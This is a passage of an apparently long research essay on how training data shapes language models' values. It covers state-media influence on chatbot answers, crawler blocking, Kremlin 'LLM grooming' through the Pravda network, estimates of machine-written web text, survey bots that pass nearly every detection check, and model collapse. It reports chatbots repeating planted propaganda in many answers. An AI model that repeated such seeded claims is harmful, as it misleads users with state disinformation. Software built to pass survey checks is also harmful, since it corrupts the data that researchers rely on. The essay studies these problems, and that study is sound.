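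This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text and observed the result, so it is the only direct evidence that state media causes the slant. But the conditions made an effect unusually easy to find. The scripted articles were the only new pretraining text this copy received, and they came last, when text tends to have a stronger effect. Tice and colleagues found a similar pattern for documents added late in training. In a commercial model's training data, by contrast, scripted news is mixed in with trillions of other tokens.

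Ordinary web pages made the model more favourable to the government even though Waight and colleagues had removed every document that matched state-coordinated media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do. But the pages also come largely from a censored web, so the missing criticism may have contributed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

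Training on scripted news affected answers in Chinese most and had less effect in languages less similar to Chinese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should therefore be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions. Both answers in each pair were translated into one language so that the raters couldn't tell which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

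With a model as the judge, the rate was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, and 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. Each company's larger model had the larger gap. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The researchers varied only the language, so these comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. Developers may have post-trained their models more thoroughly in English, or Chinese writers may sincerely hold different opinions. A government also probably has less influence over a model through the public web than through authority over its developer. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o on 99 percent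 of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese.

### Other countries and newer models

The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its official language. This excludes languages such as Spanish, in which many governments and publishers produce text. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The local-language answers were more favourable relative to the English ones in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about the same as the English ones or slightly more critical.

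This evidence is correlational, but some alternative explanations fit it poorly. The pattern did not appear for questions about the United States and China, as it should have if some languages produced warmer answers about everything. Using Spanish instead of English as the comparison language gave similar results. But countries with an unfree press also differ in many other ways, including how much their citizens write online.

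A model's favourable answer in Turkmen is poor evidence that Turkmens approve of their government, just as a pamphlet praising the king is poor evidence of its author's views when the king jails his critics.

Waight and colleagues also ran a small study of official vaccine schedules, covering more than 59 countries, and concluded that public health authorities can influence models in much the same way as propaganda does. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country.

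Journal review took almost a year and a half, and by then the companies had retired most of the models in the paper. The researchers repeated the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, and report that the findings held. They changed the methods slightly. For *Cross-National Audit*, the part of their website on the 37 countries, they excluded questions that a model refused to answer, which removed 33.6 percent of the prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state's phrases from memory. Some of that increase may come from a new instruction, given to the newer models, to continue the text without commenting on it.

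### Publishers that block crawlers

Training corpora contain state media from most of the world, not only China. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora built from Common Crawl. They used a public database to label each outlet as either controlled by its government or editorially independent, like the BBC.

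Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, mostly because pages from independent state outlets declined. Out of every 10,000 English pages, those from independent state outlets fell from about 22 to about 1, while those from controlled outlets rose from about 14 to about 18. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36 percent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025.

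Most of the fall has occurred since late 2024, as pages from independent outlets dropped several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to publishers blocking crawlers. Controlled outlets had already overtaken independent ones in 2016, when they more than doubled their pages.

The exact percentages depend on the labels. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, which count the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, although it was classed as independent until 2024. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

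State media makes up a far larger share of the written record in some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian, and government-controlled outlets account for more than half of the state media in both Uyghur and Belarusian. It also supplies 6.8 percent of the Māori pages and 6.4 percent of the Scottish Gaelic, but all of that comes from independent broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always indicate government control. In all of these languages, a few editors have an unusually large influence on a model's training data.

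For Chinese, Li and colleagues put the share at only 0.2 percent, while Waight and colleagues found 1.64 percent. Li and colleagues count pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues count the state's wording wherever it appears, and only about an eighth of their matches were on known government or news sites. Counting outlets can therefore greatly understate how much state-written language a corpus contains.

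Crawler blocking affects private publishers too. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets. These files specify which pages crawlers may collect, and the large AI companies' crawlers generally obey them. Of the outlets that a media-rating site scores high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those with low scores. Blocking was also more common among politically neutral outlets (58.0 percent) than among left-leaning (19.6 percent) or right-leaning ones (4.1 percent).

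This difference is recent. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, around 3 percent of websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, whether their audiences were politically mixed or one-sided. By 2025, 18.5 percent of the sites with mixed audiences blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7 percent of those with one-sided audiences.

Blocking probably leaves the record more one-sided, at least for English news in open corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose. They give several figures for that rise, the smallest being from 27.7 to 31.0 percent, and don't claim that blocking caused it. They also found no decline in the corpus's educational quality, so the loss seems limited to certain kinds of writing.

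Commercial developers can pay for access to some of the text they lose when publishers block crawlers. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. A company with such licences may train on a better balanced corpus than a university or small developer that depends on Common Crawl. State-owned outlets have less need to sell licences because they depend less on readers' money.

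Nobody has shown how much a change of this size alters a model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in models' training data and the models' own stances across eight policy issues. But the corpora it compared all took similar positions, and each had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The result is consistent with models adopting the balance of opinion in their training text, but it doesn't show how much a model changes when one publisher's work is missing.

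### The Pravda network

Unlike Chinese newspapers, the Pravda network, a group of websites based in Moscow, seems to have few readers. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites receives fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

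The network published so much text for so few readers that its real audience seemed to be machines. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned of this tactic in February 2025 and called it "LLM grooming". A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time.

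Such a result can happen in two ways. A model can be trained on the text, which may then influence any later answer without a source attached. A chatbot can also retrieve the text when it searches the web to answer a user's question. Retrieved text affects only that answer, usually comes with a link, and can no longer be found once the search engine drops the site. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the network's articles as entering training data, but NewsGuard's own statement, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

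Retrieval can change a model's answers. Li and colleagues gave models state media to read, then asked them which country a disputed territory belongs to. This made their answers less accurate, as measured against Wikipedia, in 8 of 16 tests and more accurate in two. When a model read only outlets from the country whose language the question was in, its answers varied more between languages, especially if the articles were in English. Reading outlets from all the countries claiming the territory made the answers more consistent but no more accurate.

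In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that data voids explain most of what NewsGuard found. A data void is a subject that reliable sources barely cover, so a search turns up whatever else exists. The researchers ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times in each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. All 34 of those citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't reported, and none came in response to prompts about widely debunked claims.

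They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. They acknowledge that their own sample is also small, since its 416 answers come from only 13 prompts.

The data void explanation is convincing for citations, but it doesn't rule out grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reason that a successful campaign would affect all kinds of prompts, but flooding the web should work first on subjects where there is little else to read. The brand experiments by Graf and colleagues suggested the same for training. Data voids can also be large. In a sample of English-language state media that Li and colleagues compared, controlled Russian outlets had published 215,984 articles and Ukrainian ones 4,066. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained material from the Russian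 side only.

Later audits had similar results. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and found by far the highest rate.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Chatbots or models | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
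|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 | about 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | a mix of well-known and obscure claims | 4 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | claims by one Russian organisation | 5 | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | subjects with little mainstream coverage | 2 | about 70% |

The rates can't be compared as measures of how readily chatbots repeat false claims, because each group chose different questions and counted answers differently. They do suggest that the results depend heavily on the subject. They don't show that the problem has gone away as models have improved. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two models in the October audit, repeated disputed or false claims in 70 percent of its answers on contested subjects. In September, The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*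 (2026) reported on an investigation by Reporters Without Borders, which found that most chatbots also give users access to Russian state outlets sanctioned by the European Union.

Better evidence of intent now comes from a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under Western sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation campaigns. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 of the agency's internal documents, which describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with networks of websites, including imitations of Wikipedia. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. The agency put at least three of the imitation encyclopaedias online before their hosting provider blocked them. These plans are weak evidence of success, and Alyukov and colleagues point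 out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

It is still unknown whether the Pravda network has changed any model through training. If its articles average 400 tokens, the 3.6 million from 2024 come to about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.01 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Graf and colleagues shifted small models' brand preferences with a tenth of that share, although post-training then removed most of the effect. The share that remains in training data is probably much less than 0.01 percent, because the network mostly copies and developers usually delete duplicates. Some developers also exclude its sites altogether, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) does. Repeating the auditors' questions with web search switched off would help to show how much, if anything, the models have learned from the network in training.

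## How much of the record is now written by machines

The Pravda network mostly republishes text that people wrote. Language models now write much of the web's newer text, usually not as part of any campaign. For example, a dog-walking business might use a chatbot to write a page about itself. Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from 10 percent to about half, largely because the studies count different pages.

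Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay. They drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and scored the text with Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, on a scale from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely machine-written). In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages scored 0.2 or more, the cutoff they used for counting a page.

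Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages dated after that, the share was 35 percent. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the snapshot were published after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center notes that these are not a random subset of the web. News stories and blog posts are probably much more likely to have a date than a plumber's home page.

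For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive, took the earliest archived copy of each, and ran its longest paragraph through a commercial detector from Pangram. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of the pages new to the archive were machine-written or machine-assisted. Pew's figure, also 35 percent, is an average over everything published since ChatGPT's release, including 2023, when the share was much lower. If both are right, the share among the newest pages must by now be well above 35 percent.

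Graphite, a search-marketing firm, looked only at articles and listicles, the kinds of pages content farms produce. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, Graphite found that machine-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and that the two have been roughly equal in number since.

The most thorough estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for errors in detecting AI text. By August 2026, 23.6 percent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

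| Source | Pages counted | Date | Share with machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite | new articles only | to May 2025 | about 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
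| Visokay and colleagues | English only, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |

The age of the pages explains most of the differences, but not the one between Pew's 10 percent and the 33 percent reported by Visokay and colleagues. Both studies used Open Pangram on English pages of every age, taken from the same archive one month apart. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text by removing menus and footers, then dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters left, which excluded 42 percent of what Common Crawl had collected. They also corrected for machine text that the detector missed. They estimate that without text extraction, the same detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 percent, but 10 is below it, so part of the gap remains. The rest may come from the cut-off score. On pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's setting flagged about 1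 percent, while the setting used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages.

### Correcting a detector's reading

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of machine texts that it catches. The share of pages it flags therefore has two parts:

observed share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

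Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen adjustment to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same formula can estimate how many articles are machine-written from an imperfect detector. Graphite's detector flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT, which Graphite treated as false positives, and missed 0.6 percent of the articles that Graphite generated itself, so its true positive rate was 99.4 percent. If it flags 50 percent of articles, the true machine-written share is (50 − 4.2) / (99.4 − 4.2), or 48 percent, so the correction is small. If it flags 5 percent, the true share is 0.8 percent, and people wrote more than four-fifths of the flagged articles.

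The correction can also raise an estimate. On one benchmark of English text, Open Pangram caught 72 percent of the machine-written passages. With that rate and a false positive rate of 1 percent, Pew's reading of 10 percent becomes about 13 percent. This is a rough estimate because the 72 percent comes from a different cut-off. The detector caught only 36 percent in other languages, so Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 17.0 percent for pages with no English depends heavily on the correction. That estimate ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent as they varied their assumptions.

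When the detector flags only about 1 percent of pages, much of that figure may be error or chance. Bestvater and colleagues report that in early 2026 it flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 1.0 percent of .edu pages and 0.8 percent of .gov pages. The .gov figure is about five of 669 pages. In 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged about five of 1,526 .gov pages. The rate has more than doubled, but with counts this small, chance could account for much of the change. For .edu pages the earlier rate was about 0.5 percent, so roughly half of the current figure is probably error. The .com rate rose from 1.1 percent, an increase far too large for error or chance to explain.

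Visokay and colleagues give much higher shares for these sites, 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. However, some false positives remain after their correction. They report that the .gov share has risen by 4.0 points since December 2021, which implies an estimate of 1.8 percent for that month, almost a year before ChatGPT. For one group of sites, their estimate for 2019 is 4.9 percent. Their estimates of the increase are therefore more reliable than their estimates of the share itself.

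Published error rates for one kind of text are also a poor guide to error rates for another. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to flag 1 percent of the human text in a benchmark. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

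Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found a similar problem with scientific papers. One of their two methods estimates the machine-written share of a collection from its adjectives, and its developers had reported errors below 2.4 percent. When applied to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before language models were widely used to write papers, it attributed 13.1 percent of the review papers to them, compared with 1.9 percent of the others. Reviews may use more of the adjectives that are common in model output. A researcher who compared the two groups without correcting each one separately would have found a large difference that machine writing did not cause.

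Their two methods disagreed even after correction. For review papers from 2025, the adjective method gave 28.2 percent, while a commercial Pangram detector, which had flagged none of the older papers, gave 43.3 percent.

### Written by a model or edited by one

The web studies count both pages that a model wrote and pages that it only edited. Detectors are much less reliable on the edited pages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely mislabelled an essay as "AI". When the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed", Pangram's error rate rose sharply. GPTZero's rose only a little, but it became about ten times as high when they also accepted less confident labels.

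*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written scientific abstracts that a language model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. A university that permits light editing would wrongly accuse students if it relied on these flags, but the flags would be correct in a study of how many pages show a model's influence. The detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of fully machine-written abstracts after these were run through software that disguises machine text.

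When a system learns human values from text, who supplied an opinion matters more than who edited the wording. If a tenant uses a chatbot to fix the grammar of a complaint about a landlord, the complaint is still good evidence of what the tenant wants. The headline figures for the share of web text written by machines therefore overstate how much human testimony the web has lost to editing, but they also miss machine text that someone has deliberately disguised.

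The web studies are also less independent than they look, because all but Graphite's rely on detectors from Pangram and would share any blind spot those detectors have in common. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector from other developers, but it did little better than chance on web pages. Pangram gave their team free use of its tools and gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant, though both teams say the company had no part in the research.

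### Where the machine text is

Every page counts equally in a crawl, but readers and developers give some pages more weight than others. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. The score can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on the site. The top tier contains only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The lowest tiers contain the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant.

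In August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages in the top tier contained machine text, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth since 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explained little of the gap.

Visokay and colleagues also define an exposure-weighted share, which weights each tier by its PageRank instead of its number of pages. The top tier has about 4 percent of the pages but 30 percent of the PageRank. Applying these weights lowers the estimated overall share from 24 percent to between 16 and 21 percent. The random clicker is only a stand-in for real readers, but Graphite found a similar pattern in search. About half of new articles were machine-written, but Axios reports that people wrote 86 percent of the articles that ranked in Google Search and 82 percent of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity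 cited.

A developer who gives extra weight to well-known sources will probably train on less machine text than a random crawl contains. Much of the machine text that remains is promotional copy for small businesses, which contained little evidence of anyone's values even when people wrote it.

The measurements are weakest for the kinds of text in which people most often say what they want. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, and it misses most large social networks. The 500-character minimum removes single posts, comments and reviews, and a long comment thread counts as one document. These figures don't show what share of product reviews or political posts a model wrote.

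### Whose values the text carries

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot for a post opposing a new parking charge. The opposition is the owner's, but the reasons, the strength of feeling and the concessions to the other side come mostly from the model. A learner can safely infer which side the owner is on, but not how much the owner cares, from the wording of the post. If the owner had asked only for a post about the charge, even the stance might be the model's.

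The best-documented difference is in tone. Dolezal and colleagues used a program to rate how positive pages were. Machine-written and machine-assisted pages averaged 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human pages. At those averages, a web that was 35 percent machine-written would score 0.47, and a learner that used the score to measure how content people are would record the increase as an improvement in their lives.

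Some of this difference may come from the type of page. Businesses use chatbots to write marketing copy, which was already cheerful when people wrote it, and the study did not compare machine and human pages of the same type. The program was also trained on tweets and processed only the first 500 characters. But human readers notice the same difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), people who were good at spotting machine text said they recognized it by its "safe" writing, consistently neutral or positive tone, and overly optimistic conclusions.

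Machine-written pages also resembled one another more than human-written pages did. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, pairs of machine pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of human pages 0.053. Both numbers are low because two random pages are usually about different things. Several businesses asking for similar copy could produce the same gap. Across 33 monthly samples, similarity and positive tone both rose with the share of machine text, but anything else that changed steadily over those years would show the same correlation.

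The study found no significant link between machine text and factual errors or uniformity of style. In an accompanying survey, 75 percent of Americans believed that machine text was bringing more errors, and 83 percent believed that individual styles were disappearing. The test for errors relied on 50 paid fact-checkers, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Surveys allow a more direct comparison of values than tone does. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from Pew's opinion polls to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback had moved them towards the views of liberal, well-educated and better-off people. Their answers matched the views of people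 over 65 and widowed people especially badly.

Those models are long out of date, but later work suggests that a slant persisted. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as left-leaning. The study measured how people perceived the answers, which is not quite the same as how far the answers are from public opinion.

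A model also tends to give the same answer each time, where a population would give many. Suppose 60 percent of people favour a policy, and a model that always favours it writes a quarter of the documents. A learner that counts documents will estimate support at 70 percent. If the model always opposes the policy, the estimate falls to 45 percent. Liu and colleagues found that models answer more lopsidedly than their training text, so this worry is not just hypothetical. On subjects where developers have trained models to be noncommittal, such as immigration in some of Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, machine text would instead make the public look more undecided than it is.

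The slant also depends on the language. Waight and colleagues found that models prompted in the language of a country with an unfree press answer more favourably about its government. Someone who uses a chatbot to write about politics in such a language may publish the government's view without having read any of its newspapers. The new page has a different author, website and wording, so a learner that checks only for copied phrases would count it as independent support.

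### Machine answers from paid raters and survey respondents

A developer who distrusts the web can instead pay people to rate a model's answers or fill in a survey. But the people who do this work online also have chatbots, and may well use them more than most people do. In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues of Americans recruited through the paid research platform Prolific, 40 percent reported using AI tools every day. According to Bestvater and colleagues, 24 percent of American adults use chatbots daily.

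*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then used a detector and keystroke records to identify pasted machine text. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and a chatbot makes summarising much quicker. The figure may not apply to preference data, because choosing the better of two answers takes one click and raters have less to gain from using a chatbot.

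If raters hand their work to a chatbot, they distort the results more than if they answered carelessly. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a third of raters click at random, the measured preference for A falls to 53 percent, and A still wins narrowly. If a third instead ask a chatbot that picks A 90 percent of the time, the measured preference rises to 67 percent, and a slight preference looks like a clear one. Collecting more ratings does not help, because the chatbot's bias does not average out. A reward model trained on these ratings partly learns to reproduce the chatbot's choices.

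Surveys that ask for written answers have the same problem. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people on a platform for research participants whether they had used language models to help answer such questions, and 34 percent said they had. The researchers also compared machine-generated answers with answers people wrote before ChatGPT. The machine-generated answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. A survey about prejudice that received many such answers would underestimate it.

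These respondents are real people who can still answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Software can also fill in the whole survey, in which case the answers come from no real person. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) describes a program, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that invents a consistent person and answers as that person would. It passed 99.8 percent of the checks that researchers use to catch bots and inattentive people. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses, which cost about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

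This demonstrates what an attacker could do but does not estimate how many respondents are already automated. Researchers cannot easily find out by counting the ones they catch, because a program that passes nearly every check is missing from the count. The correction formula does not help either. When a check flags automated respondents hardly more often than real ones, the formula's denominator (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is close to zero, and almost any true share is consistent with the share flagged.

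## What repeated training on model output does to values

A learner that mistakes machine text for human testimony gets one estimate wrong. The error can grow if developers train new models on the same text, because those models then write text for their own successors. The loop has five steps:

1. A developer trains a model on text that people wrote.
2. Users have the model generate new text.
3. They publish some of it.
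4. Crawlers collect it along with what people have written since.
5. A developer trains the next model on the collection, and the loop starts again.

Each round of training on model output is called a generation. Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety over many generations, though researchers use the term loosely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of it. Some concern how well a model predicts text, and others what goes missing from its output. The second kind matters more for value learning, since a model can write fluent prose and still leave out what a tenth of the population wants.

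### Losing views by chance

Variety can disappear even if every model is unbiased. Suppose 30 percent of people oppose a policy, and a developer trains a model on 100 documents, each written by a randomly chosen person. The sample will usually be off by a few points, so perhaps only 26 of the documents express opposition. The model learns that proportion and writes 100 new documents that roughly match it. The next model learns only from those, so nothing corrects the error. If a generation happens to contain no documents expressing opposition, no later model can recover the view.

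Let p be the share opposed, and measure variety by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no answer. This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 at 30 percent, and zero when everyone agrees. If the next generation consists of M documents, its share p′ equals p on average and has a variance of p(1 − p)/M. The expected variety is therefore

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/M = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/M)

Each generation loses 1/M of the expected variety, so a fraction (1 − 1/M)ⁿ remains after n generations. After 100 generations, 37 percent remains if M = 100, and 90 percent if M = 1,000. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for any number of options.

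The formula also holds for positions on a scale, if each model takes the average and variance of its sample and draws new positions from a bell curve with those values. Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead of M when they estimate a variance, which keeps the expected variance constant from one model to the next. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling along the way.

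Seddik and colleagues prove that a view's probability of ending up as the only one left equals its starting share. A view that starts at 30 percent therefore has a 30 percent chance of taking over completely, and one that starts at 1 percent disappears 99 times out of 100. Across many questions where a view starts at 30 percent, the average share of those views stays at 30 percent, so chance does not favour the majority on average. On each question, however, the last model's output contains only one view.

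This usually takes a long time. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. If views behave like words, their formula gives a view found in one document about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten generations. A view found in ten documents has about an 82 percent chance, and one found in a hundred is almost certain to last. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a simple model of this kind, developers could train trillions of models on a web-sized corpus before they noticed total collapse approaching.

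But M should count the documents on a particular question, not the whole corpus. Seddik and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which are trained on few examples of any one context even when the corpus is large. Opinions on abortion would take a very long time to disappear by chance, but opinions on a proposed bypass, which perhaps forty people have written about, could be gone in a few generations.

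### Overstating the common view

Models also lose variety by sharpening, which means giving the more common answer more often than the training text did. Suppose each model raises the odds of a view to the power 1.5. A view with a 30 percent share of the training text has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The first model lowers these odds to 0.28, a share of 22 percent. If each later model learns from the previous model's output and sharpens it again, the share falls to 13 percent in the second generation and 5 percent in the third.

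Over the same three generations, chance would remove only about 3 percent of the expected variety with 100 documents, while sharpening removes about three-quarters. Sharpening always shrinks the minority's share, and a larger sample doesn't slow it.

The power of 1.5 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect something like it after preference optimisation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the standard method overstates majority preferences even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The method maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Here β is the strength of the penalty. For two possible answers, the best solution is

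odds after training = (odds in the reference model) × (odds among raters)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model and the raters both favour an answer by 70 to 30. With β = 1, the trained model favours it by 84 to 16, because the formula counts the same majority twice. Smaller penalties can exaggerate a majority much more. If the reference model is evenly split and the raters divide 51 to 49, the trained model splits 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. Without any penalty, it always gives the answer that 51 percent prefer, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

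They also propose replacing the penalty with a reward for varied answers, so that the best solution reproduces the raters' proportions. In tests on two models, an adapted version brought the answers 29 and 41 percent closer to the reward model's preferences than the standard method did, but a considerable gap remained.

The raters also add a bias toward typical answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and found that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. If α is the strength of this preference, then among equally good answers the trained model raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is the same kind of sharpening as in the example. Their estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, are good evidence that the bias exists, but they are harder to turn into an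 exponent because the researchers measured typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Supervised fine-tuning is less predictable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

Sharpening also doesn't necessarily erase the rarer answers from the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name an American state, the models repeatedly named places like California and Texas. When asked for several answers with a probability for each, they gave probabilities close to how often the states appear in a large training corpus. In creative writing, this kind of prompt recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. A developer who wants to know what a model has learned about minority views can therefore ask for them. This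 doesn't help the next model trained on the web, because the web contains only the output that users published, and most users ask for one answer.

### What happens if the human text stays

Chance and sharpening probably both affected the experiment that made model collapse widely known. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Later models were markedly worse at predicting the real articles. They increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some strange text that it would never have produced.

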